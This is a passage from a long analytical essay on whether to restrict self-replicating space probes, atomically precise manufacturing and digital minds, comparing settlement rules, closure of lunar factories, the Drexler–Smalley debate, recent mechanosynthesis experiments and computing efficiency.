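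Bjørk counted about 260,000 such regions in the part of the galaxy that seems suitable for life. Cotta and Morales (2009), in *A Computational Analysis of Galactic Exploration with Space Probes*, used the same design with slightly better routes and many more probes.

| Simulation | Host probes | Small probes per host | Share of the habitable zone | Time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bjørk | 4 | 4 | 4% | 1.16 billion |
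| Bjørk | 8 | 8 | 4% | 292 million |
| Bjørk | 200 | 8 | 4% | 15 million |
| Cotta and Morales | 8 | 8 | 25% | 3.1 billion |
| Cotta and Morales | 64 | 64 | 25% | 68 million |
| Cotta and Morales | 256 | 256 | 25% | 10–13 million |

The long times come mostly from sending so few probes. Going from 64 small probes to 4,096 cut the time for a quarter of the zone by a factor of about 46. The largest fleet would need 40 to 60 million years for the whole zone, which is within Tipler's range of 4 to 300 million years for self-replicating probes. Cotta and Morales conclude that a civilization with a choice of equally fast methods should prefer the less dangerous one.

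Bjørk reasonably objects that a host probe has to work for up to a billion years and repair itself, which may be as hard as building a probe that copies itself. The simulations assume that no probe ever fails.

Launching a separate craft to every star avoids most of this difficulty. The galaxy has about 10^11 stars, so at a million launches a year, launching all the craft would take 100,000 years, about as long as light takes to cross the galaxy. At a tenth of light speed, the last craft would arrive less than a million years after the first launch. Tipler's probes would take longer because they travel at half that speed and have to stop at every star to build copies.

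So replication reduces the resources needed for exploration, but doesn't necessarily make it faster. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, objects that exploring with resources from home alone would be a tremendous drain. If each craft weighed a ton, a million launches a year would take about 700 times as much energy as humanity uses now, even with perfectly efficient launchers, but less than a ten-billionth of the Sun's output. A civilization confined to one planet couldn't supply that much energy, but one with solar collectors throughout the Solar System easily could.

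### What a settler has to carry

A flyby probe cannot settle a star system because it does not stop there. At a tenth of light speed, it covers the distance between the Earth and the Sun in 83 minutes. It can send back knowledge, but it adds none of the lives that make up most of the value at stake.

Suppose the million craft a year are instead settlement ships like Dyson's optimistic design, each with a payload of 10,000 tons and a starting weight of 400,000 tons. The fleet for the whole galaxy would weigh about an eight-thousandth as much as Mercury. Each year's ships would weigh 100 times as much as everything human industry produced in a year around 1980, by NASA's figure. They would also need 300 billion hydrogen bombs a year, so a different engine would be preferable. The ships could still reach every star in about 5 million years, including braking. It therefore looks possible for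 a rich enough home system to send 10,000 tons to every star in the galaxy.

Once settlers arrive, their machines will wear out, and a settlement that cannot make spare parts will die when its stock runs out. But a settlement that can make every part it uses can also make a second set and assemble another settlement. The ability to repair everything indefinitely is therefore very nearly the ability to replicate, and a home-industry rule would have to let settlers have that ability while preventing them from using it to replicate.

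Even if the rule worked and each ship supported 100 people forever, the galaxy would hold only 10^13 people. That is one part in 100 million of what it could hold if each star supported 10^10 people, as in Bostrom's calculation for biological people. Other galaxies would add little, because people who reached one could not build ships for its other stars. Sending a 10,000-ton payload from home to every star in the 116 million galaxies reachable at half the speed of light would require a fleet with about 70 times the Sun's mass, if each ship braked with the fission rocket that Armstrong and Sandberg describe.

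### The last few percent

The more of itself a settlement can make, the less it must bring. This capacity is called closure, and NASA's team distinguished closure of matter, energy and information. A factory has information closure only if it can control all the work itself, so one that people supervise from outside is only partly self-replicating in this sense.

Their design began with a 100-ton "seed" that would land on the Moon, unpack itself in a year and then produce its own mass every year. If all the new units helped build the next ones, output would reach 1.2 million tons a year after ten working years and nearly 4 billion after eighteen, about humanity's annual industrial output at the time.

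The engineers found no reason in principle why closure couldn't be complete. In practice, each missing part requires a new machine, which has parts of its own. If each part requires k new parts on average, the full list is 1 + k + k² + … times as long as the original. This sum equals 1/(1 − k) if k is less than one; otherwise the list grows without limit. The list doubles when k is 0.5 and grows a hundredfold when k is 0.99.

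Rare materials cause a similar problem. The study's *Feasibility* section compares factories that use different numbers of chemical elements. To get everything it needs, a factory that uses 18 elements would have to process 45 kilograms of lunar soil per kilogram of factory, while one that uses 84, in the proportions of American industry, would have to process almost 3,000. Yet either could get more than 90% of its materials from 14 kilograms of soil or less per kilogram of factory. The team suggested making 90–95% on the Moon and importing the rest as "vitamins", mostly light, hard-to-make parts such as microelectronics and ball bearings.

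Borgue and Hein (2020) made the same compromise in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, which describes a small spacecraft that could copy 70% of its own mass and would carry its microchips from home. At that percentage, each ton of imported parts is enough for only 3.3 tons of new probes.

Metzger and colleagues think the compromise fails once growth takes off, and propose a way to avoid this. They would first land about 7.7 tons of advanced equipment, including robots operated from Earth. These would use poor lunar alloys to build cruder, heavier machines, roughly at the level of 1700s technology, and each generation would improve on the last. Lunar industry would make 90% of its electronics in the third generation, 95% in the fourth, 99% in the fifth and all of them in the sixth. In the fast version, Earth would send a total of 41 tons, and lunar industry would grow to as much as 40,000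 tons of equipment and 100,000 robots. In a slower version, 12 tons from Earth would grow into 156 tons on the Moon.

They call their assessment very rough, and it leaves out the cost of developing the technology and paying the operators on Earth. It also assumes faster manufacturing than the 3D printers of the time could manage. With those printers, each generation might take ten years instead of two. But a delay of decades or even centuries hardly matters here compared with whether closure ever reaches 100%. Their plan at least shows that nobody has to launch a complete industry to get one.

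### When vital parts must come from home

Earth could limit growth by, for example, letting settlers build anything except advanced computer chips and shipping those to them. How well this would work depends on how far the settlers are from Earth.

Settling the Solar System without self-replicating machines is expensive but possible. If imports make up 5% of the new machinery, NASA's lunar factory needs 5 tons of imports in its first productive year and nearly 200 million tons a year by the eighteenth. Metzger and colleagues find that imports also grow exponentially if lunar industry never makes its own chips, and that launching the chips becomes too expensive within a few decades. Still, a ship can reach the Moon in days and most of the planets in months or years, and each ton of imported parts allows settlers to build 20 tons of machinery. If Earth can ship only a fixed amount each year,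 the settlements still grow, but at a steady rate instead of exponentially.

The arrangement becomes very fragile between stars. If a settlement at Alpha Centauri ran out of chips, its order would take more than four years to reach Earth, and the delivery would take about 260 more on Dyson's ship. The settlement would need to keep enough spares to last for centuries or accept that a delay on Earth could kill everyone in the settlement.

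Shipping parts from home would also require an unmanageable amount of material. Suppose every star in the galaxy has a billion tons of industry, 1% of it consists of parts from home, and those parts last a century. Earth's industry must then ship 10^18 tons a century. Even without counting fuel, that would use up the mass of all four rocky planets, including Earth, in about 1.2 million years, before the first shipments reached the far side of the galaxy.

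No supply line could work between galaxies. An order from the Andromeda galaxy would take 2.5 million years to arrive, and a delivery at half the speed of light would take another 5 million. On Ord's figures, the expansion of space will eventually cut off every galaxy outside the Local Group, so shipments to most settlements would at some point stop. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) notes that starships meant to replicate in other solar systems would need 100% closure. A ship carrying people would also need 100% closure.

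Rationing vital parts is therefore a poor compromise. It keeps control at home only by making settlements depend on home forever, so at interstellar distances it gives up nearly as much as the home-industry rule does.

### How much each rule would leave

The main difficulty under the mildest rule is that supervisors must be on site. Nobody on Earth can usefully supervise a factory when a question and its answer take more than eight years. People must either make the journey or begin life at the destination, for instance from stored genetic information, as Tipler suggested. A machine could build them a home without copying itself. NASA's 100-ton factory, producing its own mass each year, would finish a 10,000-ton habitat in a century. Somebody would then have to raise the first children, which is a harder and more troubling problem than building the habitat.

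If digital people are possible, they would make supervision much easier. Wiley imagines a civilization of computerized minds whose explorers and settlers travel on the same ship, and whose colony grows while the next ships are being built. The supervision rule would then add almost no burden, because the supervisors could fit in a small probe.

Under the copying ban, people would have to do some of the work that keeps a settlement growing, which revives old objections to colonies. Metzger and colleagues cite Gerard O'Neill's estimate that an orbiting colony could pay its way only with more than 10,000 people, and Robert Zubrin's argument that factories with human workers would be impractical on the Moon or in the asteroid belt because growing food would take too much energy. Metzger and colleagues think robots solve both problems. A civilization that limited its robots would have to solve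 them another way, though it would have a very long time to do so and would not need to make a profit.

Slow human reproduction is not a serious obstacle. At 1% growth a year, 100 settlers would have 10 billion descendants after about 1,850 years. Even if each settlement waited that long, then sent a ship at 5% of the speed of light to a star five light years away, people would cross the galaxy in about 40 million years. Stars shine for billions of years, so taking that long would waste around 1% of their light.

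Settlers might not want to keep expanding, however. Cotta and Morales cite estimates of how long a wave of settlers would take to spread, ranging from under 50 million years to 13 billion, the latter if settlers keep their population constant. Wiley discusses a model by Geoffrey Landis in which each new colony has a one-in-three chance of being one that founds others. Expansion can stop when colonies that don't found others surround those that do. But the model assumes that colonies never change. When Wiley let colonies die out or occasionally change their minds, expansion resumed, and with any chance of changing their minds they would eventually reach every site. It seems more realistic to assume that colonies change over millions of years.

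Other galaxies would be much harder to settle, because the payload would have to stay in working order for millions or billions of years. Weight is not the obstacle. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, their solar collectors would need about 19,000 years to launch two 10,000-ton payloads to each galaxy within reach at half the speed of light, and the fleet would use less than 1% of Mercury. (This leaves out shielding against dust.) Under the supervision rule, a ship could be kept in repair by machines able to rebuild every part of it, as long as they did not build a second ship. The copying ban would forbid those machines. The payload would then have to survive as inert cargo, or people would have to live on board and help with repairs, for some 200,000 generations on the way to Andromeda alone.

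Let q be the chance that settlers can reach other galaxies under a given rule, assuming that self-replicating probes could reach them. If the settlers can, they lose perhaps 1% to delay. If they can't, they keep at most the 55 or so galaxies of the Local Group, about one part in 10^8 of the 4.1 billion that Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest probes could reach. The retained share f is therefore almost equal to q. Nobody has measured q, and the first two values of f below are guesses.

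| Rule | Main requirement | f | Break-even probability (p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision rule | Supervisors can travel between galaxies or begin life on arrival | 0.9 | 10% |
| Copying ban | The same, without machines that can rebuild the whole ship | 0.5 | 50% |
| Home-industry rule | Small stations survive around the galaxy's other stars | 10^-18 | almost 100% |

The guess for the supervision rule is high because people need only find one way to get a supervisor to the destination, and they could take a million years to find it. The guess for the copying ban could easily be too high or too low. The value for the home-industry rule is far more reliable, because it would still be practically zero even if it were off by a factor of a thousand.

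With these values, unsupervised copying is worthwhile only if it adds less than about a 10% risk of catastrophe. Wiley thinks copying errors add far less. Filling the galaxy takes about 100 billion replications. A human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. By this analogy, the risk of a "cancerous" probe is about 100,000 times smaller than one person's risk of cancer. But a runaway probe could go on spreading, whereas a tumor dies with its host, and the analogy leaves out design flaws and deliberate reprogramming. The risk from those dangers could plausibly exceed 10%, which would make the supervision rule the better choice.

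The rule would also be easy to break, because a single decision could let a machine copy itself without permission. With 10^11 settlements, some would probably remove the restriction sooner or later. By then, though, the runaway machines would be surrounded by inhabited systems instead of an empty galaxy, and people in those systems could use their own factories to fight back. The rule may therefore be most useful at the start, when a single mistake near Earth could kill everyone.

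### If nobody can settle the stars

Some people doubt that anyone will ever settle another star, with or without self-replicating machines. Slow ships have to keep people alive or equipment working for thousands of years, and nobody has built a complex machine that lasts that long or raised a family in a sealed habitat. Fast ships need enormous energy, and a grain of dust can destroy them. A ship that arrives safely still needs an industry with complete closure, which no one has packed into a vehicle. A sceptic can reasonably accept that each problem might have a solution and still doubt that all of them do.

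Wiley also discusses Colin McInnes's calculation that a population growing at 1% a year would outrun any possible expansion. Even if its frontier moved at the speed of light, it would become overcrowded after about 8,000 years, when it had spread 300 light years. If the frontier moved at 5% of light speed, Wiley calculates that this would happen after 7,000 years, at 15 light years. McInnes expects a collapse that might leave too few resources for another attempt. This is a strong argument against relying on space to relieve overpopulation, but it applies only if growth never slows, because a population that stopped growing in time could keep spreading.

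If settlement is impossible by any means, following the three rules forfeits nothing beyond the Solar System, and it would be foolish to accept any risk for the sake of distant stars. But as with doubts about digital minds, even a one-in-a-million chance that settlement is possible leaves f practically unchanged, unless the doubter ignores such small chances altogether.

Doubts about whether people could make the journey have the opposite effect. Someone who thinks machines could make it but people never could should lower q, which raises the risk worth taking for self-replicating probes, provided that what the machines build when they arrive has value.

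The difficulty of settling the cosmos without self-replicating machines depends largely on the size of the smallest economy that can make everything it needs, which NASA's engineers said was unknown. Suppose it takes a million people, and each person needs 100 tons of ship. Sending two ships, each carrying a million people, to every galaxy within reach at half the speed of light would then require a fleet more than four times as heavy as the Earth. Early settlements could help build the fleet, but each would first have to support a million people. If a complete factory could fit on a desk, as advocates of molecular manufacturing have proposed, a few settlers might be enough.

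## Atomically precise manufacturing and its substitutes

Atomically precise manufacturing (APM) would make products by placing molecules at chosen positions, and it is the proposed way to fit a complete factory on a desk. Bostrom's estimates for digital minds also depend on APM, which he calls molecular nanotechnology. Nobody has built such a factory. Some scientists think it is impossible, and some people who think it is possible have urged everyone never to try building one.

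### A factory made of small machines

Engineer K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) covered abundance, healing and life beyond Earth, but also had a chapter called "Engines of Destruction". Its central machine was the assembler, a tiny device that would guide chemical reactions and could build more assemblers. His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) described a factory instead.

Chemists usually mix vast numbers of molecules and rely on random collisions to bring them together. In Drexler's scheme, a small arm holds one reactive molecule and presses it against a chosen spot on the product. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, shows how an arm might add carbon. The arm's tool pushes its carbon tip into a strained bond on the product, twists a quarter turn to break one of the bonds between tip and tool, then pulls away to break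 the last one, leaving the carbon attached to the product.

Computers would direct the arms, conveyors would bring them molecules, and larger machines would join the small parts into bigger ones. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle 2004) explains that the devices in such a factory can together make every part of a second factory, although no single device can copy itself.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that looked into the risks of APM, lists the performance that *Nanosystems* claims. The main figures are:

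- arms that position molecules to within about 0.1 nanometers, roughly the width of a hydrogen atom, and perform over a million operations a second
- a one-kilogram product in less than 10,000 seconds, or under three hours
- factories that can double the stock of factories in the same time
- parts that withstand a pull of 50 billion pascals, about twenty times what strong steel wire can take
- computers that perform 10^16 instructions per second for each watt of power.

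The speed comes from size, because an arm a million times shorter can move back and forth about a million times as often. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes Drexler's comparison with fast enzymes, which already process almost a million molecules a second without conveyors.

Simple arithmetic suggests that these claims are at least consistent. A kilogram of diamond has about 5 × 10^25 atoms. If each arm adds one atom per operation and performs a million operations per second, finishing in 10,000 seconds takes 5 × 10^15 arms. According to Freitas and Merkle, the smallest assembler that Drexler outlined would have about 20 million atoms. If each arm weighed as much as that assembler, all the arms would weigh about two grams.

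Reliability is harder to achieve. The small assembler could tolerate one error in 100 million operations, which would give it about an 82% chance of building a flawless copy of itself. Freitas and Merkle report that more mature systems are supposed to make only one error in 10^15. Even then, a kilogram of product would contain some 50 billion errors, so engineers would have to design it to work despite them.

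### Fingers, water and a short list of reactions

Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize for discovering a family of hollow carbon molecules, thought the idea impossible. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes his 2001 statement that self-replicating mechanical nanobots "are simply not possible in our world". He argued that an assembler would need many fingers to control all the atoms near a reaction, but that the fingers would be too fat to fit and the atoms would stick to them.

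Drexler answered in an open letter, which led to the exchange that Baum introduced in 2003. He wrote that he had never proposed such fingers, because the atoms in a molecule are already bonded to their neighbors and need nothing else to hold them. Smalley then argued that an assembler without fingers would need something like an enzyme. Enzymes work in water, he said, and nothing that does can make a crystal of silicon, steel, or most of the other materials modern industry depends on.

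On water, Drexler seems to have been right. Manufacturers already deposit silicon and diamond from gases, without enzymes. Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004) reproduces a letter in which he says he has found no scientist willing to endorse the claim that controlled chemical synthesis needs water. (He had co-founded the institute, so it is hardly a neutral source.)

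Smalley made a better objection in his last letter. He conceded that pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. Drexler had already argued that engineers could choose different conditions or a different product. Smalley expected the list of conditions and products that work reliably to remain "a very, very short list". Only experiments can settle that, and hardly any had been done by 2003.

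The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review for the US Congress, concluded that nobody could reliably predict the eventual speed, error rate or range of products of APM. It pointed out that in simple self-assembly, where parts come together on their own, the chance of a serious flaw rises with the number of parts until almost nothing works. Factories and living cells avoid this by correcting errors or discarding bad parts. An APM factory would have to do the same while working very fast and wasting almost no energy. The review found arguments that this was attainable, but too few experiments to judge them by.

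It compared Drexler's work both to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 analysis of space travel by rocket, which led to spaceflight, and to studies of space elevators, which nobody has built. The comparison is fair, because a sound theoretical design proves little about whether engineers can build it.

Open Philanthropy later interviewed five people who knew the subject, including Drexler. They generally thought some form of APM was possible in principle, though the physicist Philip Moriarty expected it to work with only a few materials. Drexler and his colleague Chris Phoenix thought developing it might take a decade with heavy investment and agreement on a route. The others expected it to take longer.

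### Carbon atoms in place

In 2026, researchers at CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company, reported using mechanical force to place pairs of carbon atoms on silicon (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*). Smalley and Drexler had argued about this kind of experiment.

The experiment used a scanning tunneling microscope, which normally moves a sharp metal tip over a flat surface and measures a tiny current between the two. Here, molecules standing on the surface served as the sharp tips, each with a pair of carbon atoms on top under a protective iodine atom. A flat silicon chip hung above them and was both the probe and the place where the product formed.

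To place a pair, the researchers removed two hydrogen atoms from the chip's coating, which left two reactive spots. They knocked the iodine off a molecule, lined it up under those spots and turned the voltage off. Then they lowered the chip in steps of 50 trillionths of a meter, checking the image after each one. Once the carbon had bonded to the silicon, they moved the chip away, which broke the bond to the molecule and left the carbon on the chip.

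This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. The team also added a second pair to an existing one to make a chain of four carbon atoms, and arranged nine pairs in an X. Their most complicated procedure needs four transfers in a row, each with a success rate between 84% and 97%. Multiplying these rates gives about a 70% chance of completing it without a mistake.

The same kind of molecule did much worse on bare silicon. In a companion study, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) found that it left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled a silicon atom off the chip instead. They then made a molecule for removing silicon, with a carbon atom in place of a germanium atom and shorter legs. It removed silicon in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at 77 degrees above absolute zero rather than the 4 degrees of the other experiments. They used it to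 remove about ten atoms one after another.

These results weaken Smalley's position considerably. Dry molecules in a vacuum reacted as intended, mostly without error, because someone moved them to the right place. When a reaction went wrong, changing the tool or the surface fixed it, as Drexler had predicted. But very few reactions have been shown to work reliably so far. Both teams identified their products from microscope images and simulations. Both papers also come from the company itself, and Freitas and Merkle, longtime advocates of APM, co-authored them.

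The experiments are also very far from a factory. A 7% failure rate is several million times what the smallest of Drexler's assemblers could tolerate, and 163 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of about 2%. At one atom a second, a single microscope would need over 10^18 years to make a kilogram of diamond. The experiments show that some of the necessary reactions exist, but not that anyone can run 10^15 arms at once.

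Another route starts with soft materials. Biochemists can make DNA that assembles itself into chosen shapes in water. They can also design new proteins by computer, work for which David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Drexler hoped to use such soft machines to build harder ones. The physicist Richard Jones told Open Philanthropy that he doubted this would work. That step might not be needed, though, if soft machines can do some of the same jobs as hard ones.

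### Giving up the replicator and keeping the factory

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, caused much of the public alarm about nanotechnology with an essay in *Wired* in April 2000. He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products could copy themselves. A nuclear weapon requires rare materials and large facilities, but a small mistake with a self-copying machine or organism might spread everywhere. The standard fear is "grey goo", tiny machines that consume living things to make more of themselves.

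Joy thought defensive shields would be as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop. He therefore called for relinquishment, which meant limiting the search for certain kinds of knowledge. The United States' decision to give up biological weapons encouraged him, but he admitted that commercial technologies would be much harder to monitor and that companies and individuals would lose some privacy.

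Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that these developments were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and oversight were the better response. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) also called Joy's thoughts about relinquishment unrealistic. Drexler agreed that the dangers were serious, but told Smalley that they made research by the United States and its allies imperative. He said that failing to develop the technology in a competitive world would amount to unilateral disarmament.

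If development is inevitable, a ban can only delay it, which is a reason not to fear bans much. The disarmament argument is stronger, because a ban that only careful countries obey would leave the technology to everyone else.

The most useful reply came from Phoenix and Drexler in 2004. Drexler (2004) summarized their paper in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, saying that systems that do not replicate themselves are a simpler and more efficient way to do molecular manufacturing. An arm bolted to a factory floor needs no engine, no way of finding food and no onboard blueprint of itself, and adding them would make it a worse arm. Open Philanthropy reports Drexler's view that grey goo could not arise by accident and that someone would have to design it.

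People would lose almost nothing on Earth by forbidding replicators that live off their surroundings. If factories can do 99.9% of what these replicators would do, the retained share f is 0.999, and the ban would be justified at any probability of grey goo above the break-even value p* of 0.1%.

This has two difficulties. First, a factory that makes factories is still a replicator as a whole, so the copying ban that settlers might adopt would forbid it. It is safer because it needs people to supply purified chemicals, power and instructions, and it stops when they stop supplying them. Second, "almost nothing" has an exception in space, where a probe that has to start an industry from an asteroid must get its materials and energy from its surroundings.

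The other difficulty is that grey goo may not be the main danger. Phoenix thought somebody would probably try to make it eventually, but both he and Drexler expected other threats first. Factories that double in three hours could produce drones, or centrifuges for enriching uranium, in quantities no inspector could track. Countries might race to build the factories, or attack rivals that were about to. A small group might be able to arm itself like a state. Drexler suggested building factories that can make only a limited range of products, none of them weapons. That would help only if nobody could alter the factories, and a determined group might start by trying to make one without the restriction.

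The narrow ban therefore gives up little but leaves most of the risk. Removing the remaining risk might mean giving up the factory itself, and how much would be lost depends on what else could do the factory's work.

### Production, medicine and probes

Some bacteria double in twenty minutes, faster than Drexler's factories would. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* estimates that products of atomically precise manufacturing might cost between $1 and $1,000 a kilogram, a range that also covers many things people get from living organisms. But living organisms can't make diamond parts or computer chips.

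Ordinary factories can make chips, but slowly and at rising cost. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out that a chip plant cannot manufacture itself, so each new generation of plants costs more, whereas an APM factory would be as cheap as the products it makes. The best substitute is a network of automated factories that can together make all their own equipment, like the lunar industry that Metzger and colleagues planned.

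NASA's 100-ton lunar factory would need about eighteen years to increase its output 40-million-fold, while an APM factory that doubled every 10,000 seconds would need about three days. At cosmic scale, slower doubling makes almost no difference, and the same would be true for the machines that dismantle Mercury. If automated factories ever achieve full closure, the long-run gap in production between them and APM would be close to zero.

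Compact probes are a similar case. APM is the most obvious way to make something like Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram replicator. Without it, engineers might have to send the 500-tonne version. Launching that with fusion rockets would take an extra 11,400 years, which would put about two millionths of the galaxies out of reach. But the lighter probe would need many spare parts for a journey of millions of years, because its smallest parts would be a few atoms wide and a single cosmic ray could ruin one.

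In medicine, people hope to build machines that repair cells from inside. Bostrom says nanotechnology might let people halt and even reverse aging. Smalley's point about water matters much less here, because the human body is mostly water and already runs on proteins. Designed proteins, altered genes and engineered cells are therefore obvious substitutes for such machines. Nobody knows how much of this repair they could do, since nobody has reversed human aging by any method.

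This uncertainty hardly matters on the total view, where a few extra centuries of ordinary lifespans are a tiny part of the future. It could matter a great deal to someone who counts only people now alive. Suppose these people have 40 years left on average and APM would give them 400. If nothing else could do this, f is 0.1 and p* is 90%. If there is an even chance that biotechnology would do the same in time, f rises to 0.55 and p* falls to 45%.

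### Computing with the power of a star

On the total view, computing is the only job for which forgoing APM could lose a lot of value. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* describes the best-known design for an APM computer, in which tiny rods slide across each other. A knob on one rod either blocks another rod or lets it pass, and enough of these crossings let a machine do logic. Nobody has built such a computer. The important claim is that computers of this kind could perform 10^16 instructions per joule, or 10^16 instructions per second per watt.

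Bostrom's figure of 10^42 operations per second for each star is about what one would get by surrounding the star with the computers proposed in *Nanosystems*, if one instruction counts as one operation. The Sun emits about 4 × 10^26 watts, so at Drexler's efficiency of 10^16 instructions per second per watt, the computers around it would run 4 × 10^42 instructions per second. Most stars are dimmer than the Sun, so the figure for a typical star would be lower.

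Today's chips fall far short of that. The most energy-efficient supercomputers on the Green500 list in 2024 performed about 7 × 10^10 high-precision operations per joule. Nvidia rates the H100, an AI chip it introduced in 2022, at about 10^15 lower-precision operations a second for 700 watts, or 1.4 × 10^12 per joule. Newer chips do somewhat better. The right kind of operation to compare depends on how much precision a simulated brain needs, which is unknown.

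If value is proportional to computing and each technology could use the same amount of starlight, f is the ratio of the efficiencies, which is 7 × 10^-6 for the supercomputers and 1.4 × 10^-4 for the H100. On these figures, nanotechnology accounts for only four or five of the fifteen powers of ten between Bostrom's totals with and without digital minds. A civilization that gave up APM but ran minds on ordinary chips would still have at least 10^9 times as many people as one with only biological people.

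Even a loss of four or five powers of ten would by itself put p* above 99.9%. But that estimate compares Drexler's machine, which might take centuries to develop, with chips that engineers have already improved on. It would be fairer to compare the machine with the best conventional chips that could eventually be made.

A switch has to use much more energy than the random jostling of heat, or it will flip by accident. At room temperature that jostling amounts to about 4 × 10^-21 joules. If a reliable switch uses a hundred times as much, and a lower-precision operation takes 2,000 switches, the operation uses 8 × 10^-16 joules. That is about a thousandth of what the H100 uses, and it makes f about 0.12. These are rough guesses, and they leave out wires and memory, which in real chips often use more energy than the switches. Still, they suggest that most of the gain is physically possible without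 APM.

The human brain is better evidence because it exists. If it performs 10^17 operations a second, as Bostrom estimates, and uses about 20 watts, it gets 5 × 10^15 operations per joule, half of what Drexler claimed for his computers. Cells build brains from proteins and fats in warm water, without diamond arms.

| What does the computing | Operations per joule | Operations per second with the Sun's full output | f | p* |
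|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler's nanocomputers | 10^16 | 4 × 10^42 | (comparison case) | |
| Supercomputers of 2024 | 7 × 10^10 | 3 × 10^37 | 7 × 10^-6 | 99.999% |
| H100 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 5 × 10^38 | 1.4 × 10^-4 | 99.99% |
| Conventional chips near the limit set by heat | 1.2 × 10^15 | 5 × 10^41 | 0.12 | 88% |
| Something as efficient as a brain | 5 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^42 | 0.5 | 50% |

The last row depends heavily on the estimate that a brain does 10^17 operations a second, which Bostrom gives as an upper figure. If a brain does the equivalent of only 10^15, its efficiency is a hundredth of the value in the table and f is 0.005. A mind on one of Drexler's computers would then need a tenth of a watt instead of ten watts, so living tissue would be a much poorer substitute. The rows for chips would not change, because running a mind would take a hundredth as many operations on any computer.

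A civilization doesn't know in advance which row it will end up in. Suppose engineers have an even chance of eventually matching the brain without APM, and otherwise never improve on the H100. Then f is 0.25 and p* is 75%. f stays near 10^-4 only if one is almost certain that nobody will ever build a computer much better than those of 2022.

Another weakness of conventional chips is their weight. A server with eight H100s weighs 130 kilograms and draws about 10 kilowatts. Enough servers to use all the Sun's light would weigh about four-fifths as much as the Earth. If builders had only Mercury's mass, they could use about 7% of the light, and f would fall from 1.4 × 10^-4 to 10^-5. Lighter designs would help, but rare elements might run out long before the rock did. APM would have an advantage here because it could do a great deal with carbon, which is common.

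Atomically precise manufacturing is easier to replace for data storage. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a hypothetical one-kilogram memory that holds some multiple of 6 × 10^23 bits. A kilogram of ordinary DNA could already hold about three times 6 × 10^23 bits, at two bits per base pair. Reading and writing DNA is slow, which would be a serious drawback in a running mind but not in an archive.

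None of this settles the question for people who think each extra life adds less value than the last. On the simple logarithmic scale with a unit of one life, going from 10^38 minds to the roughly 10^34 that H100s could support in the Virgo Supercluster loses only a tenth of the value, so the acceptable risk is 10% even if chips never improve.

### What a ban would have to cover

Doubts about whether APM would work change these thresholds less than one might expect, because a factory that never works provides no benefits but also can't arm anyone. The figure to compare with p* is therefore the chance of catastrophe if the factory does work, and doubting that it will work does not lower that chance.

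On the total view, the case for ever accepting a large risk from APM depends almost entirely on computing, and it weakens as the chance of a brain-like substitute rises. If that chance is 90%, p* is 55%, still far higher than any risk people would accept for cheaper goods. Someone convinced that APM would probably end in a catastrophic war could reasonably prefer to give it up permanently. An estimated risk of 10% would not justify a permanent ban on these numbers, but it would be an excellent reason to wait.

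Waiting looks fairly practical. The people Open Philanthropy spoke to thought that a sudden jump in dangerous capabilities was very unlikely to surprise a close observer, unless someone ran a secret project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The work currently needs expensive microscopes, an extreme vacuum and temperatures near absolute zero, and bans have tended to work best when a technology needs visible equipment. A desktop factory that could copy itself would be extremely hard to ban, so any ban would have to take effect before anyone built such a factory.

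A ban on APM would also have to define it, which is hard because conventional chipmaking may also reach atomic precision. The National Research Council calculated that if the smallest features in mass-produced chips kept halving every five years, factories would be patterning individual atoms in the 2040s. If the ban covered that too, it would rule out some of the conventional chips that are supposed to replace APM, and f would be lower than the table suggests. If it didn't, a company could get most of the way to Drexler's factory by making better chips. A ban on machines that can make all their own parts would separate APM from chipmaking more cleanly, because chipmakers could still place atoms as precisely as they liked.

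## Digital minds

A computer, however efficient, adds lives to the universe only if a mind that matters can run on it. On Bostrom's figures, digital minds multiply the possible number of lives by about 10^15. Newberry expects a future of about 10^30 lives, most of them digital. A civilization that gave up digital minds could therefore settle every star and still lose almost all of those lives. But giving them up would be no loss if digital minds couldn't feel anything, and it would be the better choice if most of them suffered.

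### Copying a brain

One way to make a digital mind is to copy an existing brain. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) divides this process into three steps. First, technicians preserve the brain, slice it and scan every slice at a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometers. Software then traces the cells and their connections in the images and estimates how strongly each cell affects the next. Finally, a computer runs the resulting model with a simulated body and surroundings.

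Emulating a brain would require understanding how its parts behave, but not how the brain produces thought. Emulation in this sense is possible only if there is some level of detail below which a simpler model can replace the brain's finer workings.

An emulation has to reproduce the causes of behavior as well as the behavior. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It might copy the writer's style very well, but if someone asked about a childhood event the diary left out, it would probably make something up. A true emulation would remember the event or report that it had no memory of it.

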